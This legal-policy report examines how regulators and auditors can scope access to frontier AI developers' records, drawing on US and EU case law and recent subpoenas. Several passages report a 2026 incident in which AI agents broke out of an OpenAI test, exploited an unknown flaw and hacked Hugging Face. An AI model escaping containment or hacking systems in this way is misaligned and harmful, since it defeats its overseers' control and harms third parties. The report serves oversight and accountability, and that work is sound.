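# Limiting Regulator and Auditor Access to AI Developers' Records to Legitimate Questions

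## What records AI developers hold and who asks to see them

The companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers) keep extensive records of how they train, test and use those models. Regulators and auditors ask to see these records. Regulators are public bodies with legal power to demand records or to inspect. Auditors are outside assessors without public authority who work under contract, by invitation or by legal appointment. Both often need facts that only internal records contain, but they can end up seeing much else while looking for them. The usual remedy is to limit the scope of access in advance by specifying the question it serves, the record types, people and dates it covers, the methods of examination, and the permitted uses.

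Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a developer ran its promised danger tests before putting a new model to internal use. Four or five documents might settle it, including a dated test report and a log entry from the day employees first got the model. But these documents sit among millions of others, including engineers' chat messages, customers' conversations, product plans and reports of unfixed security holes. Automated work adds more records. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigator does not know beforehand which documents hold the answer, and the developer, which has a better idea, also has an interest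 in what the answer is.

### What each record can show, and what its exposure can do

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer might want into four groups. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself, procedural information covers the rules for carrying that out, operational information covers what staff actually do, and technical information covers the models and the computer systems around them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the same groups for internal audit, a company's own checking function that reports to its board. Records in the later groups generally give stronger evidence of what actually happened, but they would also generally do more damage if leaked, which makes it hard to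 set the scope of a reviewer's access.

Board and risk papers are the main structural records. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can learn from unredacted minutes whether a model went into use despite an unresolved safety concern on record. A leak might embarrass directors or reveal commercial plans, but it would be of little use to an attacker. The weakness of these papers is that they show what a company intended, which may differ from what it did. Equifax, the US credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them.

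Procedural records, such as test protocols, system documentation and approval emails, are enough to answer some questions. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of capability. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR based its recommendations on procedural documents alone. But records that describe a safeguard can also help people get around it.

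Internal messages, such as emails and chat threads, are operational records that can show who knew of a problem, who approved an exception and whether anybody objected. They also contain legal advice, salary discussions and the tentative opinions of people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing. Incident reports are operational records too, and an investigator can learn from them what failed, when the company found out and what it changed afterwards. Homewood and colleagues point out that a record showing the company knew of a harm and did not respond may help to establish negligence in a lawsuit, though this is a drawback of disclosure only from the company's point of view. They give internal reports, including those with details of an incident, a low confidentiality rating, while Gomez and colleagues rate incident records medium to high. The higher rating seems right for AI incidents,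 because a report that explains how an agent escaped could help someone cause another escape.

The technical group holds most of what is peculiar to AI:

- **Evaluation results** are the scores, methods and outputs of tests on a model. They show whether a test took place, when, and how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, which matters because a half-hearted test tends to find nothing. A full report on adversarial testing also lists the attacks that worked.
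- **Transcripts** record single runs of a model or agent, sometimes with its written reasoning (chain of thought). They are the natural source for what an agent did and in what order. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found a previously unknown software flaw, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts, so a transcript of that work may double as a guide to exploiting the flaw.
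- **Training logs** are the records a training run leaves: settings, data used, scores over time, saved versions and episodes of behaviour. They help with questions of origin. METR wants investigators to be able to run automated classifiers over training data, The Decoder reports, for instance to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. Exposure would hand a competitor much of the developer's method, and the data may include personal information.
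- **Model weights** are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Whoever copies them can run it, and no one can recall a stolen copy.

People often ask for a model's weights when something smaller would do. A developer saves versions of the weights as training proceeds, and Gomez and colleagues propose checking that the version in use is the one that passed the safety tests. A hash function can do this. It computes a short string from a file, and a change to any number in the file will, for practical purposes, always produce a different string, so if two strings match, the versions match. An investigator making this check needs the strings and some assurance that the developer computed them honestly, but does not need to hold the weights. But researchers studying why a model behaves as it does may need white-box access, which lets them see the model's internal workings, while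 black-box access shows them only inputs and outputs.

Users' conversations don't fit neatly into the four groups. Homewood and colleagues don't list them separately, though they warn that logs can expose personal data. Conversations are sometimes the best evidence of how a product treated a real person. *OpenAI faces multistate regulatory probe and Florida lawsuit* reports that, in one case, investigators allege a suspect used ChatGPT as a "sounding board" to plan an attack and that the chatbot gave advice. Exposing conversations mostly harms people outside the dispute, who may have written about their illnesses or marital troubles and will probably never learn that an official read what they wrote. A developer negotiating over access to its records has less reason to protect these people's privacy than its own secrets.

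### Compelled and voluntary access

Compelled access is access that the developer must give by law or face a penalty. Its forms differ in who does the searching. Under a document demand, the developer searches its own files and hands over what it judges the demand to cover. US agencies often use a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable written order to produce documents or answers before any lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each in October 2026. In an inspection, officials examine the premises or systems themselves. A warrant lets officers search and seize with a judge's prior approval. In court disclosure, called discovery in the US, a party to a lawsuit gives records to the opposing side under a judge's supervision.

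State attorneys general have used these powers against OpenAI the most. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, is part of an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California served a subpoena about model security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Florida's subpoenas concern how the company handles users' threats to harm themselves or others. GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats* describes simultaneous civil and criminal investigations, so a document that OpenAI produces for the civil case could matter to the criminal one.

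A government can require AI developers to hand over information without first suspecting them of wrongdoing. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the US President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Commerce Department apparently relied on this section in early 2024 to make developers report safety test results. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Under a standing duty of this kind, every developer has to answer the same question at the same point, so nobody has to justify singling one out.

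Developers negotiate the terms of voluntary access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant it through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This access can still be extensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Separately, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, read the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, for a limited time and at a limited rate.

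Outsiders working inside a company may well learn more in a week than a regulator does in a year of correspondence about a subpoena. But the company chooses what to show them and can refuse their next request, while a regulator can go to court if it is refused. An auditor who hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which puts some pressure on the company if the audit's readers care about the result.

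### Fishing expeditions

A fishing expedition is a demand for records in the hope of finding wrongdoing, with no defined question that the records would answer. In *Just Say "No Fishing"*, Thornburg (2006) judges that the metaphor has been trite for more than two hundred years. Justice Holmes did the most to establish it in US law on regulators' powers, through the Supreme Court opinion he wrote in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924).

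The FTC had received complaints that tobacco companies were regulating the resale prices of their goods. It asked the courts to make the American Tobacco Company open all the letters and telegrams it had exchanged with its jobbers, the middlemen who bought from it, during 1921. It wanted the same and more from a second company, P. Lorillard, including correspondence with salesmen and trade associations. The Commission claimed an unlimited right of access to see whether unlawful practices might exist. The Supreme Court refused. Justice Holmes would not believe that Congress had meant to authorise "fishing expeditions into private papers", and thought it contrary to first principles of justice to search everything, relevant or irrelevant, "in the hope that something will turn up".

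Despite its broad language, the opinion rests on a narrow reading of the statute, which gave the FTC access to "documentary evidence". Holmes read this as covering only documents that are evidence, so the agency had to show some ground for supposing that the papers it called for contained what it was after. He left open whether Congress could explicitly authorise a general search, and later decisions have given agencies much more latitude. Holmes considered the main wrong to be the search without a reason. He called expense, interrupted business and lost trade secrets "the least considerations", though a company would raise those objections first today.

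Thornburg, writing about civil lawsuits, objects that the fishing metaphor can replace analysis and hide the real grounds of a decision. The warning also applies to demands for AI developers' records, because the length of a demand proves little about whether there is a precise question behind it. In June 2026 a coalition of states served OpenAI with a subpoena covering advertising, user retention, health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, model sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user) and company policies, according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. The list is broad, but there may be a precise question behind each topic, and the list alone does not show whether there is. A demand about a single topic may also lack a clear question. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced an investigation into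 OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the Hugging Face hack, which names one event but already states the conclusion. The useful test is whether the person making the demand can say what they want to find out and why these records would show it.

### Too broad and too narrow

Access can be too broad or too narrow for its purpose. If it is too broad, people with no need to know see trade secrets, private conversations and security weaknesses, and each extra copy of the records adds to the risk of theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers are to blame, but it does show that giving outsiders access can lead to security incidents. Overly broad access also makes the investigator's job harder,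 because the few useful documents have to be found in a much larger delivery.

If access is too narrow, the investigator may confidently reach a wrong answer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified view as enough to judge the whole. For example, a reviewer who sees only the test report may certify that the tests took place, unaware that engineers then trained the model for another month and that staff are using the later version. The company then holds a clean finding, which is worse than no finding because it discourages anyone from looking again.

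Excessive demands for records are likely to get more attention than demands that are too narrow. A developer knows immediately when a demand is excessive and has lawyers to object. When a demand is too narrow, the regulator or auditor doesn't receive the records that would have revealed the mistake, and only the developer's employees could point it out.

### The worked example: danger tests before internal use

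The question about danger tests is a good worked example because it is small and seems to have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, a document setting out how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published one by May 2025. In its framework, the developer promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before employees begin using it in their work. Employees are now using a new model, and a regulator has reason to doubt that the developer tested it first.

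Such a doubt could realistically arise about a developer's internal use of its models. Outsiders can try out a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see one that only employees use. Gomez and colleagues note that external checks still largely do not cover the risks of using models internally before release.

To answer the question, the regulator has to establish what the developer promised, which tests it ran and when, when internal use began, and whether employees received the same model that the testers examined. The promises are in the developer's public framework. The other facts are in evaluation results, access logs and the record of saved versions. Customers' conversations are irrelevant because no customer has used the model.

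The framework may not specify whether "internal use" begins when five researchers first try the model or when the whole engineering staff gets access, so the developer and the regulator could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs. If the dates do look wrong, the regulator will want to know whether someone decided to skip the tests or lost track of them, and would look for the answer in internal messages.

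## Legal tests for whether a demand is justified

A regulator may doubt that a developer tested its new model but have no evidence that it didn't. Whether the law entitles the regulator to the developer's access logs depends partly on whether officials demand documents or inspect the premises, and partly on whether they act under US or EU law. A US agency can demand documents from a company that it does not suspect of anything. The European Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it inspects a company under competition law, the field that has produced most of the European case law on the subject. The company normally has to admit the inspectors and challenge the inspection afterwards, whereas a US company can usually have a judge review a document demand before it hands anything over.

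### Document demands in the United States

When the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC in *American Tobacco*, it required some ground for supposing that the papers contained evidence. It dropped most of that requirement in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The Labor Department had subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to find out whether they were obeying federal wage and hour law. The publishers objected that the Department had not first shown that the law covered them. Justice Rutledge, writing for the Court, answered that the Department could use the records to find out whether it did.

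Rutledge also regarded a subpoena as milder than a search, because no officer enters the building or takes anything away, and the company can contest the order in court before obeying it. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant, therefore applies to a subpoena in a much weaker form. An agency can issue a subpoena before anyone has filed a charge or complaint, as long as Congress authorised the investigation, the documents are relevant to it, and the agency does not describe them too broadly or vaguely.

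In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Jackson gave this test the wording that courts still use. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and then required them to file detailed reports on how they were complying. The companies objected that this was a fishing expedition. Jackson upheld the reporting requirement even assuming that it was. He wrote that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

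Jackson reasoned that agencies are not courts. A court waits for parties to bring it a dispute, and judges had once imposed the same restraint on agencies: "The courts could not go fishing, and so it followed neither could anyone else." He thought an agency was more like a grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes, which may act on mere suspicion or just to check that nobody is breaking the law. So even a demand that came from "nothing more than official curiosity" could be lawful. The remark was hypothetical, since the salt companies were already under an order and the FTC had an obvious reason to check on them, but later courts have applied it generally.

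The argument applies well to AI developers. If regulators could ask only when they already had evidence, they would learn about a skipped test only when somebody leaked it. But the *Morton Salt* test does little to screen out a demand with no real question behind it. Jackson's remaining limit was that an investigation exceeds the agency's power if it is too sweeping and too unrelated to the matter properly under inquiry. The protection this gives depends on how the agency defines the matter. If the agency says it is investigating possible violations of consumer law by AI companies, nearly all of a developer's records are relevant. *Morton Salt* therefore prohibits only those fishing expeditions that go outside the agency's own subject.

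Some statutes add requirements that the Constitution does not impose. The FTC Act requires the FTC to state, in each civil investigative demand, the conduct under investigation and the provision of law that it may violate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a similar duty, and in 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to enforce a Bureau demand that did not meet it. The Bureau had told an accreditor of colleges only that it was investigating unlawful acts "in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges", which was too vague for the judges to assess relevance. This duty to state the conduct is probably more useful than the constitutional test for tying demands to a question.

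The Supreme Court added a check on motive in *United States v. Powell* (1964). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to re-examine the William Penn Laundry's records for years on which it could still collect tax only if there had been fraud. The Court required the IRS to show that the investigation had a legitimate purpose, that the inquiry might be relevant to that purpose, that the IRS did not already have the information, and that it had followed the required administrative steps. The IRS did not need probable cause to suspect fraud. A court should also refuse to enforce a summons issued for an improper purpose, such as harassing the taxpayer or pressing him to settle another dispute. Courts have applied these conditions to other agencies.

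A company that claims a demand has an improper purpose has to prove it, but the evidence tends to be in the government's files. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer may question IRS agents about their reasons for issuing a summons only if the taxpayer can point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith.

A company can also object to the expense of complying, but this objection rarely succeeds. The D.C. Circuit held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that the company must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. A company that sells software for reading documents will find this hard to show, because it could use that software to help it comply.

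### Entry to premises in the United States

Officials who want to enter a building face a stricter test, because they generally need a warrant if the occupant refuses. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let a housing inspector in without one. It ruled the same way for the owner of a locked warehouse in *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day. But the Court also made these warrants easy to get. An inspector does not need reason to believe that the particular building breaks the rules, as long as the inspection follows reasonable standards set beforehand, such as checking every building of a certain age.

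In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector tried to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner asked whether anyone had complained and learned that the agency's selection process had turned up his company without a complaint. He refused entry and won in court because the statute purported to allow inspections without a warrant. The Court added that a judge could issue a warrant based on a general inspection plan drawn from neutral sources. Such a warrant limits the inspector's discretion and the scope of the visit, but it does not require suspicion of a violation.

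In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business has a reduced expectation of privacy. The government must still have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by limiting the time, place and scope of the search.

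Los Angeles tried to use this exception for hotels. A city ordinance made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. An administrative subpoena that the owner could challenge before a judge would be enough, and an officer who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. For an AI developer, the equivalent of guarding the register would be an order to preserve its logs while a judge considers whether the regulator may read them.

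The Court in *Patel* counted only four industries it had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Justice Sotomayor remarked that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. A government lawyer might well argue that running a frontier AI company does. But the *Burger* exception also depends on detailed regulation that puts owners on notice of inspections, and AI developers have so far faced little such regulation. For now, officials will probably need consent or a warrant to enter a developer's offices.

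### Inspections in Europe

In January 1987, European Commission officials went to the German chemical company Hoechst to look for evidence of price-fixing in plastics, but Hoechst refused to let them in. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice decided that business premises did not have the same protection as homes, but that the Commission still could not intervene arbitrarily or disproportionately. The Commission has to state the subject and purpose of an inspection and clearly indicate the presumed facts it intends to investigate, so that the company can see why the inspection is justified and how far it must cooperate. It does not have to list the documents it wants. The Court observed that the power to search would be of little use if inspectors could ask only for documents they could identify precisely in advance.

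A stated suspicion justifies little unless someone can check its basis. *Roquette Frères* (2002) sets out what a national judge may check when the Commission needs the judge's permission to use force. The judge may require a detailed explanation showing that the Commission has information giving reasonable grounds for suspicion, and may refuse coercive measures that are arbitrary or excessive. However, the judge may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is a good idea.

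In *Nexans v Commission* (2012), the EU's General Court applied the requirement to the breadth of an inspection. The inspection decision covered electric cables in general, but the Commission had evidence only about high-voltage underwater and underground cables. The court annulled the decision for all other cables. This is the most useful of the European cases for setting scope, because the court narrowed the question to match the evidence. An American court applying *Morton Salt* would compare the documents with the question, without narrowing the question itself.

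In March 2023, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to inspect companies from the French supermarket groups Intermarché and Casino. The Commission suspected the companies of exchanging commercial information, mainly because of what suppliers had told its officials in interviews. The officials had written up their own notes but had not formally recorded the interviews. The General Court had excused this because the interviews took place before the Commission formally opened an investigation. On appeal, the Court of Justice disagreed and held that officials must record any interview they hold to collect information about the subject of an investigation. Without these interviews, the Commission had too little evidence to justify the inspections.

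The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, looks mainly at whether someone independent checks what officials do. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the competition authority had inspected a bakery company and fined it for not cooperating fully. The Court found, by four votes to three, a violation of the right to respect for the home and correspondence, because no judge had authorised the inspection beforehand or effectively reviewed its necessity, length and scope afterwards. Effective review at either point might have been enough to avoid a violation.

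*Italgomme Pneumatici and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned tax inspections at business premises. Italian law gave inspectors almost unlimited discretion over when to enter and what to examine, and companies had no effective way to have a court review those decisions. The Court found a violation and told Italy to change its rules, including by preventing indiscriminate access to documents unrelated to the purpose of an inspection. It objected more to the lack of limits and review than to the lack of suspicion, so a European country can probably still run routine checks if it limits them properly.

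European and US law differ on whether investigators need grounds for suspicion, but not for every kind of investigation. The European Commission must have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it inspects a company under competition law. A US agency can demand documents, or get a warrant for a civil inspection, without such grounds. A weaker form of the European requirement applies to written requests. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information from a cement maker because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely to explain its many questions. However, the Commission can question companies in a general inquiry into an economic sector without suspecting any one of them, and American police need probable cause for a criminal search warrant.

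### Demands made for a bad reason

A demand can formally satisfy *Morton Salt* even if the official behind it wants to punish the recipient. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that companies' advertisements had appeared beside antisemitic posts on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Texas and Missouri sent Media Matters investigative demands, which federal courts blocked. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of material, including its editorial methods, its budgets and its communications with other groups that rate websites.

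Media Matters sued, arguing that the demand was retaliation for its reporting. To win such a case, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protects its speech, that the government took action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused that action. A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025. That October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the judge's order (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

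The majority inferred the FTC's probable motive from the circumstances. Before his appointment, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had spoken of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts. He had also hired people who had publicly insulted Media Matters. The demand was very broad, and it omitted the statement, required by the FTC's own statute, of the conduct under investigation and the applicable law. The FTC attached only a general resolution, issued sixteen months before the article, that authorised it to investigate any violation of any rule the FTC enforces. It added an explanation seven weeks after sending the demand, by which time Media Matters had sued.

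Judge Walker's dissent is somewhat persuasive. He pointed out that the FTC had sent seventeen demands in an investigation of advertising boycotts, and that the record contained no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker before the investigation began. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown that the other demands were equally sweeping. It also called the facts unique and warned that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial, including a presumption that agencies act in good faith. Even a hostile agency can win if it shows that it would have sent the same demand without the hostility.

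No appeals court gave a final answer. *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at a hearing on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) records that the parties ended the appeal on 1 May and that Media Matters dropped its suit on 4 May, after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. This was a good result for Media Matters, but the precedent it leaves is only a preliminary order on unusual facts.

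The Supreme Court has made it easier to bring such a challenge. New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. He asked for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. His office had received no complaints from the public about First Choice, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). Lower courts threw out First Choice's federal lawsuit, holding that it would suffer no injury until a state court ordered it to comply.

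On 29 April 2026 the justices unanimously reversed in *First Choice v. Davenport* (previously *First Choice v. Platkin*, before a change of attorney general). Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names burdens the freedom to associate "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding". Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) adds that a promise of confidentiality did not remove the injury, since governments also suffer leaks and hacks. The Court decided that First Choice could sue in federal court now, and sent the case back for the remaining issues. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as finding a likely First Amendment violation.

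An AI developer would struggle to argue that its training logs deserve the same legal protection as a list of donors. It would have a better argument if an agency asked for its contacts with journalists and campaign groups, or perhaps for the names of users who had discussed politics with a chatbot.

Political hostility to what a company does is not enough to defeat a subpoena either. The Justice Department subpoenaed QueerDoc, an online provider of gender-affirming care, and a district judge quashed the subpoena as politically motivated. Scarcella (2026), in *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*, reports that a federal appeals court reinstated it on 14 August. According to ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026), the court held that President Trump's goal of ending such care was not improper and could not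 justify quashing the subpoena. The court was the Ninth Circuit, which also covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The ruling makes sense because elected officials usually investigate things they want to change. But wanting to end a practice, which is allowed, can be hard to distinguish from wanting to punish someone for defending it.

### How and when a developer can challenge a demand

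Most disputes over an FTC demand begin with negotiation. The company's lawyers meet FTC staff and try to agree on a later deadline or a demand that covers fewer people or a shorter period. If that fails, the company can petition the Commission itself to narrow the demand or set it aside. The petition is normally due within twenty days of the company receiving the demand, or by the compliance date if that is sooner, although the FTC can extend the time.

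The petition asks the agency to overrule itself, which it is often unwilling to do. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten working sessions before it petitioned in January 2026. The Commission denied the petition, and NewsGuard sued. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the FTC withdrew this demand the same day it dropped its demand to Media Matters.

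A company that loses its petition ordinarily has to wait for the FTC to go to court. An FTC demand carries no penalty until a court orders compliance, and under the Supreme Court's 1927 decision in *FTC v. Claire Furnace*, a company normally cannot sue first. It can refuse to produce the documents and raise its objections when the FTC applies to a district court. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the demand was already harming its speech: collaborators had stopped communicating with it, and its staff had held back from some reporting. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters' lawyers were citing *First Choice* in support of the exception two days after that ruling. A developer whose only complaints are cost and trade secrets would still have to wait for the FTC to act.

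The trial judge can enforce the demand, remove some categories of records, shorten the period it covers, impose confidentiality conditions or refuse enforcement. Disobeying an order to comply is contempt of court. The trial judge's decision usually stands, because the Supreme Court held in *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) that appeals courts should defer to it.

State attorneys general follow their own states' procedures. In California, the head of a state department can issue an investigative subpoena and, if the company refuses, ask the superior court to order compliance. California's Supreme Court adopted the *Morton Salt* test for these subpoenas in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). After *First Choice*, a company can challenge a state's demand directly in federal court if the demand is already burdening its First Amendment rights.

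A company facing a European Commission inspection is much less able to delay. If the Commission has ordered the inspection by formal decision, the company must submit, and the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing. The company then has two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision. If the court does so, the Commission cannot use what it found, but its officials may already have read the documents. The Commission must give better reasons under European law than the FTC must under American law, but most of the checking happens too late to keep the documents private.

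### The FTC's demands and California's subpoena

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 and has not published them. Most of what is known about their contents comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi (2026) for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that the agency was looking for potential violations of consumer protection law.

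The length of each demand, more than 50 pages, will matter little in court, since the one that courts blocked in the Media Matters case had only 16 pages. The more serious objection is that the FTC may lack authority over these incidents. Its job is to police unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers, but when a developer's agents break into another company's computers, the victim is that company. The FTC would have to connect the incidents to something the developers told their customers, or argue that the developers' security was so poor that it was unfair to the public.

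On that reading, the FTC can use the four categories to compare what the companies promised in marketing materials and privacy policies with what they did, as shown by records of incidents and safeguards. A court applying *Morton Salt* would very likely find all four reasonably relevant. It would also not require the FTC to prove its authority over rogue agents in advance, because *Oklahoma Press* lets an agency investigate whether the law applies. Objections to particular requests might have a better chance, for instance if the FTC has asked for every document "relating to" safety over several years, but the public doesn't know whether it has, or how it described the suspected conduct. It would be careless for the FTC to have omitted that description again after the Media Matters case.

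Anthropic might also allege retaliation. It had warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its share offering to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that this appears to confirm the warning.

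To prove retaliation in court, Anthropic would have to identify the speech that provoked the FTC and show that the agency would not have acted without it. The evidence for this is rather weak. OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic, and the FTC told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received demands to testify. The investigation also followed real incidents. OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

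California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, and the subpoena's text is not public either. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) links the subpoena to incidents "resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models. The office was formally investigating the Hugging Face hack and monitoring whether the AI industry obeys California law. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* also describes the subpoena as part of a broader probe of the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

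An investigation of the hack would easily pass any of these tests, including the European ones, because nobody disputes that the hack happened. The tests differ on general monitoring. *Morton Salt* allows it so that the state can assure itself that a company is obeying the law. In an EU competition case, a court following *Nexans* would ask what evidence the authority had about each of the other risks and strike out those for which it had none.

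Alabama did publish its August subpoena about the same hack, and the text shows how a demand about one event can reach well beyond it. The Alabama Attorney General defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include the events in OpenAI's blog post and anything "relating to" them, and addressed the subpoena to six OpenAI entities with all their employees and affiliates. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that one of the sixteen requests is for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns. Those people may well know what went wrong. But in its announcement, the state also asks for "all potentially relevant" material, which leaves OpenAI to guess what the state considers relevant. A judge could reasonably tell Alabama to be more specific.

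California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state can now also seek documents through discovery, and a judge will assess those requests against the claims in the lawsuit.

### The danger tests again

Suppose first that the regulator in the worked example is the FTC. It would argue that the published safety framework was a promise to the public and that breaking it was deceptive. The developer could answer that no customer had used the model or relied on a promise about internal testing. That might be a good defence in a lawsuit, but under *Oklahoma Press* it would probably not stop the FTC from getting the documents.

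The rest of the *Morton Salt* test is easy to satisfy. A demand for the test reports, the access log for the first weeks of internal use and the record of saved versions is definite and plainly relevant. If the developer has already given the regulator a dated test report, *Powell* is a reason not to ask for it again. But a much wider demand, for all internal messages about the model from the past year, would probably pass too, because the messages are "reasonably relevant" to whether someone decided to skip the tests, even though most would be about other things. A judge might trim that request if the developer objected, but the test does not require the regulator to start with the logs.

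To inspect a US developer's offices, the regulator would need either the developer's consent or a warrant. It could get a warrant without suspecting the developer of a violation if it adopted a neutral plan to check the test dates of every new model above a certain size. It would also need a statute giving it the power to inspect.

Under the standard that the European Commission has to meet in competition cases, a regulator would need some evidence for its suspicion. An employee's account that colleagues were using the model in March and a test report dated April would probably justify an inspection limited to that model and those months, but would not justify an inspection of the developer's safety practices in general. The officials would also have to record the employee's interview properly, or a court might disregard it and annul the inspection.

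## What AI laws allow officials to inspect

The inspections in the cartel cases were based on EU competition law. When the European Commission wants an AI developer's records because of what its models might do, it relies on the EU AI Act, which has separate rules on access. California and New York also have AI safety laws, but these mostly require developers to publish or submit information and give officials little new power to conduct inspections.

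Under the AI Act, officials' powers depend on whether they are asking about a model or a system. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can do many different tasks, and an AI system, such as ChatGPT, is a product built on a model.

| Provision | What it covers | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Request documents and information |
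| Article 92 | General-purpose models | Test the model, if necessary with access to its weights and source code |
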